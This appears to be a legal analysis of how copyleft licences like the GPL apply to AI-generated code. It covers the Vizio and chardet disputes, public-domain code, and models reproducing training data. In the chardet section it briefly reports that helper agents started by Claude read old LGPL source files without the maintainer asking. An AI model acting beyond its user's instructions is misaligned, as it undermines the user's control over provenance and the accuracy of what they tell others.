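Artifex makes Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and offers it under either the GPL or a paid commercial licence. Hancom, a South Korean company, built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or publishing its source code. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a contract claim to proceed alongside the copyright claim. Artifex had alleged that Hancom used Ghostscript without a commercial licence and publicly described its use as licensed under the GPL, and the judge considered this enough to allege a contract. She ruled that copyright law did not preempt the claim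 on the facts alleged, and later that the price of the commercial licence could be a basis for damages. The parties settled before trial. Most GPL projects do not sell commercial licences, so they would have no such price on which to base damages.

*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* goes further because the plaintiff is suing as the purchaser of a television (FOSS Force, 2025) and does not rely on owning any of the code. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Conservancy bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. Dissatisfied with Vizio's responses, it sued in 2021. FOSS Force (2025) lists Linux and BusyBox among the programs involved.

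The Software Freedom Conservancy originally argued that it was a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract between others because the contract was meant to benefit them. It asked for specific performance, a court order requiring Vizio to hand over the source code as the contract requires, and sought no money. Copyright law doesn't usually offer this remedy.

Vizio moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law preempted the claim. In May 2022 the judge sent it back to state court because the duty to supply source code added an "extra element" that copyright does not cover. Vaughan-Nichols (2022), in *Software Freedom Conservancy wins big step forward for open-source rights*, took the ruling to show that the GPL is both a copyright licence and a contract. That reads a little too much into the ruling, since the judge was deciding which court should hear the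 case, not whether Vizio had agreed to a contract.

The state court's rulings have been mixed. On 4 December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy, which shows only how she was leaning before the lawyers argued. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, she was inclined to find that Vizio and the Conservancy had made a direct contract when the Conservancy's systems administrator, Paul Visscher, requested the source code. She tentatively rejected the third-party-beneficiary grounds, mainly for procedural reasons.

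Vizio then won a motion on a narrower issue (DLA Piper, 2026), which was whether version 2 requires manufacturers to let people reinstall modified software on their devices (Today's General Counsel, *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License*, 2026). Owners cannot install modified software on these televisions without Vizio's keys, and heise online's *TV Software* raises the question of how buyers could then check that their television runs the published source code. Version 3's rule on installation information addresses this problem, but it does not apply to programs licensed only under version 2.

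The trial was due to start on 12 January 2026, but the judge was still busy with another jury case. A further ruling in February, on whether consumers can sue, did not end the dispute. Torque News reported in June that the trial had been rescheduled for 10–19 August 2026, and no outcome appears to have been reported by early December. A final win for the Conservancy would bind other courts only if an appeals court upheld it in a published opinion.

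### Contracts over code that nobody owns

The programs in Vizio's televisions had copyright owners, so Vizio needed permission to copy them. The GPL gave Vizio that permission, which was valuable. If an agent wrote the whole traffic program and no one owns it, people don't need permission to copy it, so the GPL doesn't give them the same benefit.

A contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. In exchange for sharing its source code, the router company would get only permission to copy a program it is already free to copy, since the GPL disclaims all warranties. The company also hasn't shown that it accepted the terms. Section 5 treats distribution as acceptance because distributing the program without the license would be illegal, which isn't the case here.

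The GPL's wording may also exclude code that has no copyright. Version 3 defines the program it covers as "any copyrightable work" licensed under it, and its permissions last for the term of the copyright. If the traffic program has no copyright, it doesn't meet that definition, and nothing the router company does with it counts as propagating or conveying. Version 2 likewise applies to works with a notice "placed by the copyright holder". So even a court willing to enforce the GPL as a contract could find that the company had promised nothing about this code.

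A programmer could get around these problems with a separate agreement, by keeping the program on a private server and giving copies only to people who promise to publish their changes. The copy is the consideration for that promise. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) supports this approach. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for paying customers. The Seventh Circuit assumed that, after *Feist*, the listings had no copyright, but it enforced the licence anyway.

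Federal law might still override a contract claim based on the GPL. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, if they concern works of the kind that copyright covers. The Seventh Circuit thought that contract claims usually survive because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The Second Circuit was stricter in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a lyrics website that didn't own the songs, claimed that Google had broken its terms of use by copying its transcriptions, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim.

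A promise to supply source code has the best chance of surviving preemption, because copyright gives nobody a right to receive source code. That promise was the extra element in *Vizio*. A promise not to distribute copies except on certain terms looks much more like the right copyright would have given, and a programmer who obtained it by contract would be recreating a copyright that Congress did not grant. The programmer could answer that section 301 covers only works of authorship, and that a program without an author isn't one. This argument is untested, and even if it avoided preemption under section 301, a court could still find that the contract conflicts with Congress's choice to leave such material free to copy.

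The direct-contract theory in *Vizio* may not depend on copyright. If a manufacturer includes a written offer of source code with its product and a customer accepts, the manufacturer might have to provide the code whoever wrote the program. But manufacturers make such offers because the GPL requires them to, and a company that believes nobody holds copyright in the code can omit the offer.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. The court in *ProCD* said that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the database in the street. Suppose the router company promises the programmer that it will publish its changes, then sells a router to a customer who copies the traffic program and gives it to a rival manufacturer. If someone owned the copyright in the program, the rival would need the owner's permission and would have to meet the GPL's conditions to get it.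 But if nobody does, the rival can build the program into a closed product because it has promised nothing, and the programmer's only possible claim is against the first company. The programmer could make that company promise to give copies only to people who sign the same agreement, but free software is supposed to be shared without signatures, and a program distributed on those terms would no longer be under the GPL.

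## What happens to a GPL program that contains code nobody owns

Most GPL programs with AI-generated code also contain a lot of code that people wrote. Those people or their employers own that code, so the GPL still binds anyone who copies the whole program, but not someone who copies only the code that nobody owns.

### Why unowned code does not void the licence

Under section 103(b) of the Copyright Act, the copyright in a derivative work or compilation covers only what its author contributed and does not change the status of the existing material. A 1976 House of Representatives report, included with the official text in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, calls this the section's most important point and says that people commonly misunderstand it.

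In 2009, for example, Seth Grahame-Smith published *Pride and Prejudice and Zombies*, which keeps most of Jane Austen's text and adds scenes with zombies. He gained no rights in Austen's sentences, which have long been in the public domain, but he still had copyright in his own. The same is true when the unowned material is added later. If volunteers write a program and an AI agent then adds a module, the volunteers still own what they owned before.

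Someone may also own the copyright in how the parts are chosen and arranged. According to the House report, a compilation can consist of items that could never have been copyrighted individually. FSFE compares software modules to the AI-generated pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn* and says that a developer who chooses and arranges modules creatively can own the structure of the program without owning the modules.

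A distributor who adds unowned code to a GPL program still gives recipients the permissions the GPL requires if they license everything they can, add no restrictions and supply all the source code. Version 2 requires anyone who distributes a modified program to license it "as a whole" under the GPL, and nobody can license code that nobody owns. If failing to license that code were a breach, adding one AI-generated function to a GPL program would make the program illegal to distribute. But the condition is meant to give recipients certain permissions, and they don't need permission to use public-domain code.

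Under section 7 of GPL version 3, a copyright owner may attach extra permissions to one part of a program. People can then use that part separately under those permissions, while the program as a whole stays under the GPL. A part in the public domain is in much the same position, except that the law, not an owner, gives people the freedom to use it.

### The precedent of code by federal employees

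Long before coding agents existed, GPL programs contained unowned code written by US government employees. Section 105 of the Copyright Act denies copyright to works of the US government, which are works that federal officers and employees prepare as part of their official duties (reprinted in University of Iowa Pressbooks' *17 U.S.C. §§ 103, 104, 105. Subject matter of copyright*). A program that a NASA engineer writes at work is therefore in the public domain in the United States.

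The Free Software Foundation discusses such code in its GPL FAQ. If federal employees wrote an entire program, the government cannot release it under the GPL, because the program is in the public domain and the GPL depends on copyright. The program is still free software, since anyone may use and change it. If the employees improved an existing GPL program, the government can release the result, and the Foundation sees no problem with this. The improvements are in the public domain, but the improved version as a whole is still under the GPL. Anyone may freely use the public-domain part of a combined program if they can identify it and separate it from the rest.

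We the People, the White House's petition website, is an example. According to a project notice that a reader quoted in LWN's *"We the people" source released* (2012), the site's code had no domestic copyright under section 105, but the project was under GPL version 2 or later because it used GPL code.

The Foundation's answers are not law, and no court appears to have ruled on a GPL program with public-domain improvements. But the Foundation publishes the licence, and its answers agree with section 103(b).

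AI-generated code is harder to deal with than federal code for two reasons. First, whether code is a federal work depends on who wrote it and for whom, which is usually easy to establish, but the status of AI-assisted code depends on how much a person contributed, and courts haven't settled how much is enough for copyright. Second, the government can own copyrights transferred to it, so an agency that wants a GPL program can hire a contractor to write one and either take over the copyright or require the contractor to release the program under the GPL. A project can't do the same with an AI agent's code, because there is no copyright to transfer.

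### A program of 10,000 lines

Suppose a firewall program licensed under version 2 of the GPL has 10,000 lines. Volunteers wrote 7,000 of them by hand. Given a few short prompts, an AI agent generated a 2,000-line module that draws traffic charts, and nobody changed it. The agent also generated the 1,000 lines that read the settings file, but a volunteer then reorganised them by hand and rewrote parts. Assume a court would find that the charts module has no author and that the volunteer owns the new structure and the rewritten parts of the settings code.

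If the router company ships the whole program, it has to meet the GPL's conditions for all 10,000 lines. Section 2 covers "each and every part regardless of who wrote it", and section 3 requires the source code for every module. The company must release the source code of the charts module, including any improvements it has made, because the volunteers' permission to copy the rest of the program depends on it.

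The router company might argue that this is copyright misuse, because the volunteers are using code they own to control code they don't. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce a program's copyright for misuse because the standard licence barred customers from writing competing software for 99 years. The company's argument seems weak, because Lasercomb's customers could not write a competing program even if they copied nothing from Lasercomb, whereas the router company can avoid the GPL by shipping the charts module without the volunteers' code.

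If the company ignores the GPL, the volunteers can ask a court to stop it from distributing their code. Such an order would stop router sales until the company removed that code. The volunteers may recover less money than they would if people had written the whole program. Under section 504(b), an owner can claim the profits from infringement, but the defendant may deduct profits it can trace to something else, such as the charts module.

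A company that copies only the charts module has no obligations to the project. It may change the module, build it into a closed-source product, charge for it and delete the licence text.

*Matthew Bender v. West* (1998) is a useful parallel. West published court opinions, which are in the public domain, with its own summaries and index headings. The Second Circuit held that a competitor, HyperLaw, could copy the opinions from West's books after removing those additions.

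The company still needs to check that nobody owns any part of the module. Agents usually read the surrounding code before they write, and if this one copied or adapted a volunteer's function, the volunteer still owns any of their expression that remains in the module. The module's calls to other parts of the firewall are less of a concern because they are short and mostly dictated by the code they connect to.

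Suppose the company puts the charts module and 500 of the handwritten lines into a larger program of its own, then distributes that program. If those 500 lines contain expression that copyright protects, the company must release the entire program under the GPL. If they contain only standard steps that a judge would filter out under *Altai*, the company has no obligation under the GPL.

If the company copies all 1,000 lines of the settings code, it also copies the volunteer's structure, so the GPL applies. But the company may freely take a function that the volunteer left as the agent wrote it, or the agent's whole first draft if the project's history still contains it.

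The unofficial draft from Apache says that protection is limited when nobody can separate the human and AI-generated parts of a work. That may limit what an owner can claim, but it also makes the generated code harder to copy on its own. If the 2,000 generated lines were scattered through 200 files, a company could hardly copy them without copying handwritten lines too. The online guide *Government best practices* says that code civil servants wrote stays in the public domain whatever licence covers the whole program, but wishes readers "good luck" in telling which code that is. A project's exposure therefore depends on where the generated code is as well as how much there is.

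### As the generated share grows

Suppose the firewall stays at 10,000 lines, but every year the project replaces a tenth of each kind of code. Agents generate nine-tenths of the replacements from short prompts, and people write the rest.

| Years from now | Handwritten lines | Generated lines | Generated lines restructured by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4,540 | 4,870 | 590 |
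| 10 | 3,090 | 6,560 | 350 |
| 20 | 1,730 | 8,150 | 120 |

After ten years, nobody owns most of the program. A company that ships all of it has the same obligations as before, because it is still copying about 3,000 handwritten lines. But a company that wanted to escape the GPL would now have less code to replace. At the start it would have had to replace 8,000 lines that people wrote or restructured, and after twenty years only 1,850. It would have to write the replacements without copying the old code, and if someone owned the program's overall structure, it would have to change that too.

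Enforcement also gets harder. Each contributor can sue only over code they own, so after twenty years enforcement may depend on a few people who wrote parts of the 1,730 lines that still have owners, and who may have lost interest or died. A defendant would argue that those lines are too functional for copyright to protect, and would have less code to challenge.

The table overstates the loss because agents often edit a function instead of replacing it, and the edited version may keep much of the original author's expression. Old releases also keep their copyright protection, so someone who copies today's firewall ten years from now will still be copying 7,000 handwritten lines.

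### How much copyleft loses

Some free-software developers think this matters little. sicpers.info's *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* argues that if AI-written contributions have no copyright, nobody can take away their users' freedom. In *Human authorship?*, on the news site LWN, jani (2025) took it as obvious that derivative works of copyleft code must remain copyleft, whoever or whatever makes the changes.

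The argument on sicpers.info is right that the contribution itself will always be free to copy. But copyleft also protects the users of later versions. As with permissively licensed code, a company can improve the charts module, sell the improved version in a closed product and refuse to give customers the source code. Those customers can still download the original module, but they cannot study or fix the version that runs on their routers.

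jani is right about modified versions that still contain someone's copyleft code. But a new module that an agent wrote without copying any of that code is not a derivative work, and the GPL covers it only when someone distributes it as part of the larger program.

FOSS Force's *No Human, No Copyright* warns that developers may be unable to license a vibe-coded project under the GPL. The warning is fair for a program that an agent wrote from short requests, but it doesn't apply to the firewall, because its volunteers can license the code they wrote.

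For mixed programs, the loss depends mainly on whether other people want the whole program or just a part. An operating-system kernel is hard to use in pieces, so a company that wants one has to copy a lot of code that people wrote. A library of audio filters is easy to divide. If agents wrote most of the filters from short prompts, the GPL still protects the library from someone who copies all of it, but a company may need only one filter.

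### Whether closed software suffers equally

William Null, commenting on the FOSS Force article, argued that the GPL would be unnecessary without copyright, because people could freely copy and change Windows too. To change it, they might need Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from compiled programs. On this view, the human-authorship requirement harms closed software at least as much as free software, so the GPL's supporters have little to fear.

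The human authorship requirement applies equally to closed and GPL programs. If an AI agent wrote all of a closed program, copyright would not stop a customer from giving copies away. A contract might bind the customer, but not a stranger who received a copy. The federal ban on breaking digital locks might not help the vendor either, because section 1201 covers locks that control access to works "protected under this title", and this program would have no copyright. GPL developers would mind such copying much less, since they want people to share their program.

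But companies can still protect closed software by keeping its source code secret, and if they run a program on their own servers, customers never receive even a compiled copy. Decompiled code from Ghidra is a poor substitute for source code because it usually lacks the original comments and most of the names that explain what the code does. AI systems may make it easier to understand, but anyone who wants to change the program still has to do work that a GPL program's source code makes unnecessary.

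Companies can take more unowned code from GPL projects than they give back. A company can download an unowned module with its comments, tests and history, improve it and keep the improvements secret. The project's developers may lawfully copy the company's unowned code too, but they usually don't have access to it.

The difference between closed and GPL software is larger when a program mixes human-written and AI-generated code. Someone who pirates a closed program normally copies all of it, including whatever people wrote, so the vendor can sue even if the human share is modest. A GPL project publishes its source code, which makes each part easy to find and remove, so a company that carefully removes the human-written parts may copy nothing that anyone owns. Closed software probably loses less protection than free software, unless its source code leaks.

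### Proving which lines people wrote

An owner who sues over a mixed program must prove that the defendant copied code that a person wrote, but the registration may not identify that code. Section 409(9), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 4*, requires only "a brief, general statement" of what the claim covers, so the firewall's certificate could exclude "AI-generated code" without identifying where it is in the program.

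*SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023) shows how a case can fail at this point. SAS, which makes statistical software, accused World Programming of copying parts of its program's design. World Programming produced evidence that much of the material was unprotected, including elements that matched an early, uncopyrighted version of the program. The trial court then required SAS to show which elements it could still claim. It found that SAS had not done so and dismissed the copyright claims. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal, with one judge dissenting.

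The decision applied Fifth Circuit law, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. But a company that copied part of the firewall could use the same approach, pointing to commits that name an agent as co-author and asking the volunteers to show what remained once the agent's code was excluded. The volunteers would need evidence for each part they claimed, perhaps from people who contributed years ago and can no longer be found.

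Examining the code is unlikely to show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Detection software relies on patterns of style, and code has few. Many projects use automatic formatters that remove personal habits, programmers follow shared conventions, and AI systems learned to write code from human examples. A programmer who lightly edits an agent's work can disguise it further.

AI also makes it harder to prove copying. Copyright owners usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to their code and produced something similar. In the discussion that jani started, another reader imagined two people who ask the same AI system for simple web services, one to track sleep and the other to track blood sugar, and get programs that are 95% identical. Fifteen years ago that would have looked like clear evidence of copying, but now each person could say the similarity came from the AI system.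 Handwritten oddities, such as a joke in a comment or an unusual bug, may become more useful as evidence of copying, as the fictitious subscribers in Rural's telephone directory were.

Before anyone sues, uncertainty about who wrote the code tends to protect the project. A company that copies the charts module without complying with the GPL, and later learns that a volunteer wrote half of it, has infringed that volunteer's copyright, even if the mistake was honest. A cautious company may therefore decide that complying is cheaper than investigating the module's history. Once a case reaches court, the uncertainty helps the company instead, because the volunteers have to prove what they own.

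Developers have a reason to hide their use of AI, since companies can also use labels on generated code to identify which code they may take. FSFE expects some developers to feel encouraged or pressured to hide it, and warns of serious legal problems later. In a lawsuit, the defendant could demand prompts and chat logs and question contributors under oath. A project that had concealed an agent's work would then have to explain the concealment as well as prove its claim.

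### False copyright notices

If an agent wrote an entire source file, the copyright notice that the GPL's instructions recommend may be false. Claiming copyright in public-domain material is often called copyfraud, the title of a 2006 article by the law professor Jason Mazzone.

Section 506(c) of the Copyright Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *17 USC 506*, makes it a crime to place a copyright notice on something "with fraudulent intent" while knowing that the notice is false. Distributing or importing copies with such a notice is also a crime if done with the same knowledge and intent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1855. Protection Of Copyright Notices*, an archived guide for prosecutors, gives the maximum fine as $2,500 and says that private parties cannot sue under the provision. A company that wants to use the charts module therefore can't sue under section 506(c) over a false notice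 on it.

This provision poses little risk to an honest developer. As with an inaccurate registration, someone who sincerely believes that their prompts made them an author does not know that the notice is false. A company that redistributes the file and keeps the notice, as the GPL requires, has no fraudulent intent either. The notice is also accurate if a person wrote a substantial part of the file, because it does not imply that they wrote every line.

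Section 506(e) covers false statements in registration applications. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1856. Copyrights -- False Representations*, the government must prove that the applicant knowingly misrepresented a material fact, and the maximum fine is again $2,500. A developer who knows that an AI agent wrote a module but tells the Copyright Office that a person wrote it runs a greater risk than one who only leaves a standard copyright notice on the file.

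Developers face a more practical risk when they try to enforce a copyright they know they don't have. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice can owe damages and legal fees to the people it harms. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal court in California held the voting machine maker Diebold liable for using such notices against people who had published its internal emails, because it must have known that copyright law allowed some of that publication. Diebold agreed to pay $125,000. A maintainer who knows that an agent wrote the charts module without human help could likewise be liable for demanding that a website remove a copy of it.

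The Copyright Act encourages precise notices on works that consist mostly of US government material. A copyright notice normally stops defendants from seeking lower damages by claiming they infringed innocently. Under section 403, a notice on a work made mostly of government material has this effect only if it identifies which parts are copyrighted or which are not. Congress has not made a similar rule for AI-generated material, but a project could voluntarily write its notices this way.

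GNU, the free-software project Stallman founded, already gives its maintainers similar advice about public-domain code. They should check that the code is in the public domain, then record its authors and status at the top of any new file they copy into a project. GNU does not ask for this note when they merge public-domain code into an existing GPL file. The firewall's maintainers could label the charts module as AI-generated and claim no copyright in it, while keeping the ordinary notice on files that contain the volunteers' work. Their notices would then be accurate, but any company that read them would know it could take the module.

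## When AI rewrites or reproduces copyleft code

A company that wants to avoid the GPL's terms could ask an AI system to write replacements for the handwritten parts of the firewall. An AI system trained on the firewall's public code might also reproduce some of it for a company that has never heard of the project. In both cases the volunteers still own what they wrote, and the dispute is over whether the new code contains any of it.

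### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text so that other programs can read it correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a Python port of C++ code from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It inherited Mozilla's licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a weaker copyleft licence in the GPL family. Closed-source programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard says the library is downloaded more than 130 million times a month.

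The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes chardet's maintainer, Blanchard, complaining in 2021 that he could not change the licence because the original code was under the LGPL. On 2 March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) described as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". It had the same name and public interface, and ran up to 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0. Claude had written it in five days. Blanchard, who works on chardet in his spare time, thinks it would have taken him months alone.

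Two days later, after 15 years away, Pilgrim opened an issue on the project's GitHub page titled "No right to relicense this project", Meeker recounts in *The Chardet Controversy*. He argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code, so version 7.0.0 was a modified version of it and had to stay under the LGPL. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

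In the reply that Willison quotes, Blanchard conceded that he knew the old code well and that nobody had kept the people writing the new version apart from those who knew the old one. But he said such separation is only a way to ensure new code is not a derivative work, and that he could show directly that the new version was not derivative by measuring how similar it was to the old one.

### Clean rooms and what Claude had seen

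The separation he meant is called a clean room. One team reads the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which never sees the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Copyright forbids copying but not independent creation, so the second team can defend its code even if it turns out very similar to the original.

No law requires a clean room, but it can produce useful evidence. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode that controls Intel's processors. NEC had an engineer without access to Intel's code write a new version, which also resembled Intel's. The court accepted this as strong evidence that the chip's design, not copying, explained the similarities.

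Blanchard wrote the requirements himself and had Claude write the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to use any GPL or LGPL code. He calls this an approximation of a clean room. But he had worked on the old code for over a decade, and Claude's training data included it. Meeker suggests that AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who builds the program. That doesn't work well when the AI has learned from the code it is supposed to replace.

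To test Claude's recall of chardet, Blanchard asked it to describe the design without looking anything up. Claude got most of the design right but left out several components and invented names for others. Blanchard concludes that it could not reliably reproduce the source code from memory. The test is weak evidence for that because he asked for a description, not the code.

Claude also read some of the old code during the rewrite, although Blanchard had said in his first reply that it had no access to the old source tree. The full transcripts, which he later published, show that he told Claude to consult three old files, mostly his own work, to reuse facts such as which languages use which encodings. On 27 February, helper agents that Claude had started also read the old library's main detector file without his asking. By then Claude had finished the new detection engine, and the agents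 were working on compatibility with older versions.

Git, the system that records the project's changes, attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. This probably understates what other people own, because Git attributes each line to whoever last changed it, and a changed line may keep much of the original. Blanchard acknowledges that the file contained design patterns from Mozilla.

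The LGPL allows anyone to copy and read the source code, so reading it was not a violation, but having read it makes copying easier to prove.

### Whether the new chardet is a derivative work

A copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copied material includes a substantial amount of protected expression. Evidence of access helps prove copying but doesn't make the copied material any more protected. The Ninth Circuit used to accept weaker similarity when the evidence of access was strong, but it abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). Pilgrim therefore can't win by showing exposure unless the new code still contains some of the old expression. Blanchard also cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a program is not a derivative work unless it incorporates protected material from the original. Copying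 a program's structure can be enough, even if the exact text isn't copied.

Blanchard's main measurements come from JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. It converts each program into a sequence of tokens, such as "start of a loop" or "function call", and looks for matching runs. It ignores names and layout, so renaming variables doesn't affect the result.

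| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The maximum is a better guide than the average to whether one version derives from another. The average fell to 3.3% in version 6.0.0 because Blanchard had added a lot of new code for training its language models, but he agrees that this version was still a derivative work, since it kept the old detection code. The maximum did not fall to 1.3% until the rewrite. JPlag found only three matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0: a list of imports, standard code for reading command-line options, and a false match between unrelated lists.

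A second tool, Copydetect, compares individual files. Its highest score was 59%, for a three-line file that looks much the same in any Python package. It found 10% similarity between the old and new main detector files. Some of that similarity came from the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose, and some from a table of equivalent encodings and a way of counting empty bytes. A court would probably filter out the table and the counting method under *Altai* as facts and standard technique. As for the interface, the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java's interface was fair use.

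Blanchard also points out that Git attributes none of the new version's 3,931 lines to Pilgrim. This adds little, because Git attributes all of them to Blanchard, who says he did not write the code by hand.

Corbet gives a better reason to distrust similarity scores. An AI system can easily rewrite a program in a different style. If Claude had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the scores would have been low even though most people would consider the translation a derivative work. *Altai* supports this objection, since the court compared the structure of the two programs even though Altai had replaced the copied code.

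The structure of chardet did change, though. The old version ran many detectors side by side, each keeping a running score as it read the text, and picked the one with the highest score. The new version passes the text through 12 stages that either identify the encoding or narrow down the candidates. Blanchard notes that Google, IBM and a Firefox developer each built encoding detectors that use similar techniques, which suggests that the techniques the old and new chardet still share are standard practice. IBM's detector is weaker evidence, since it drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet. Sumner's translation of Bun keeps the original's structure, so Corbet's comparison fits Bun better than chardet.

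Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 must be under the LGPL. He commented that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression from earlier versions in the new one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meeker thinks this is probably right. Blanchard chose and ran the comparisons himself, but both versions are public, so anyone can check for surviving expression. On that evidence, the rewrite is probably not a derivative work.

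Even if some old expression survived, Pilgrim could sue only over his part of it. Much of the original structure came from Mozilla's code, and later contributors own what they added.

### Who can license the new version

If version 7.0.0 is independent of the old code, Blanchard still needs a copyright in it before he can license it to anyone. In his first list of requirements, he asked for accuracy, speed and a "clean, modern design", which are ideas that copyright doesn't protect. He says he was deeply involved in designing, reviewing and revising the code. Reviewing doesn't make him an author, but choosing an original structure might, as it might for the developer who gives an agent detailed pseudocode. The published transcripts should show whether he or Claude proposed the 12 stages, and few AI-assisted projects have such good evidence.

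Blanchard weakens this claim in his answer to Pilgrim, where he explains that he had Claude write the code partly to keep his own memory of the old version from shaping the implementation choices. The more of those choices Claude made, the less of the new code is his. He could still argue that he designed the new structure and left only the details to Claude.

There are four possible combinations of answers:

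| Protected expression from the old code? | New expression by a human author? | Who owns the library | What someone who distributes it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Blanchard, for the human part | Follow Blanchard's licence |
| No | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The old owners, for what survives; perhaps Blanchard, for what he added | Follow the LGPL for the library as a whole |
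| Yes | No | The old owners, for what survives; nobody owns the rest | Follow the LGPL for the library as a whole |

If there is no old expression, the question of Blanchard's authorship affects only whether users have to keep the MIT notice. Either way, a company can build an improved chardet into a closed product.

If the library still contains expression from the old code, Blanchard had no right to release it under the MIT license, and a company that distributes it without following the LGPL infringes the copyright in that code.

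Blanchard could also lose part of his own copyright under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any part of a work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. If he used the old code unlawfully, the new code he wrote around it could therefore have no copyright owner, even though a person wrote it.

Most people who use chardet only run it, so none of this matters to them. The licence matters most to companies that distribute modified versions and to the maintainers of Python's standard library.

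On 24 March 2026 Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which does not even require users to keep a notice. He says this avoids the question of whether AI-generated code can be copyrighted. It nearly does, since users who are allowed to do anything with the code have little reason to ask whether they needed permission. But it does not resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if the library still contains LGPL code, Blanchard can't release it under 0BSD either.

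chardet's *Changelog* now describes version 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, and marks most changes since then as the work of Blanchard "via Claude". Version 7.6.0 came out on 14 August. No lawsuit over the change of licence appears to have been reported by early December, and no US court has ruled on an AI rewrite of copyleft code.

### What cheap rewrites mean for copyleft

The GPL has never stopped anyone from writing an independent program that does the same job as a GPL-licensed one. The GNU project itself began by writing free replacements for the parts of Unix, a proprietary operating system. But the high cost of a rewrite protected copyleft in practice, because most companies found it easier to follow the licence. Blanchard accepts that AI has removed much of that cost and that critics who call his method a recipe for stripping licences have a legitimate concern.

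A company that rewrites a GPL program also has to maintain the result. Meeker argues that maintenance usually costs more than following the licence, and that other people may not trust the new version enough to use it. The chardet rewrite avoided the trust problem because Blanchard already ran the project and kept its name. A company without that advantage would have more trouble attracting users, though it may not need any if it only wants the code for its own product. Maintenance may also cost less if AI agents do it.

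Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reported in November that Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, was moving its code from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL will give the project stronger conditions to enforce against anyone who copies its code or uses AI to make a derivative work, but it will not help against a rewrite that contains none of the project's expression.

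### When a model reproduces code from its training data

A language model can also copy code without anyone asking it to. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in billions of lines of code, and it mostly learns general patterns. But if the same file appears in thousands of repositories, or has unusual wording, the model may learn to predict it almost word for word. A programmer who types something like the start of that file may get the rest of it as a completion.

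In 2021, for example, the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot producing a famous function from the video game *Quake III Arena*, including the original programmers' comments. The game's source code is under the GPL, but nothing in the completion indicated that.

Suppose an agent working for the router company writes a 300-line routine that nearly matches one of the firewall's handwritten routines. The human-authorship requirement means the agent's output gains no new copyright, but the volunteers keep their copyright in what the agent reproduced, just as the author of a book still owns the copyright in the words on a photocopied page. The company would therefore be wrong to argue that anyone may use the routine because AI-generated code has no author.

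Ignorance is also no defense for the company, because copyright infringement does not require intent, and even unconscious copying counts. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", although it accepted that he had not copied the tune deliberately. Honest ignorance can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work, but a court can still order the company to stop distributing the code.

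Unlike Harrison, the router company's programmers may never have come across the original. The volunteers would have to argue that the company copied their code through the model, which had learned it in training. Indirect copying should be enough in principle, since someone who copies a pirated book infringes without ever having seen a genuine one. The company could answer that the model produced the routine independently, because there are few sensible ways to write it. If there are so few, merger would probably defeat the claim even if the code was copied.

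AI companies dispute who is responsible for such copies. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs, which they say it copied in training and in Claude's output. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic argues that the training was fair use and that its users cause any copying in the output. The court had not ruled on either argument as of the October report. If it accepts the argument about users, programmers who use AI systems will bear more of the risk. Either way, a company that distributes copied code is responsible for doing so.

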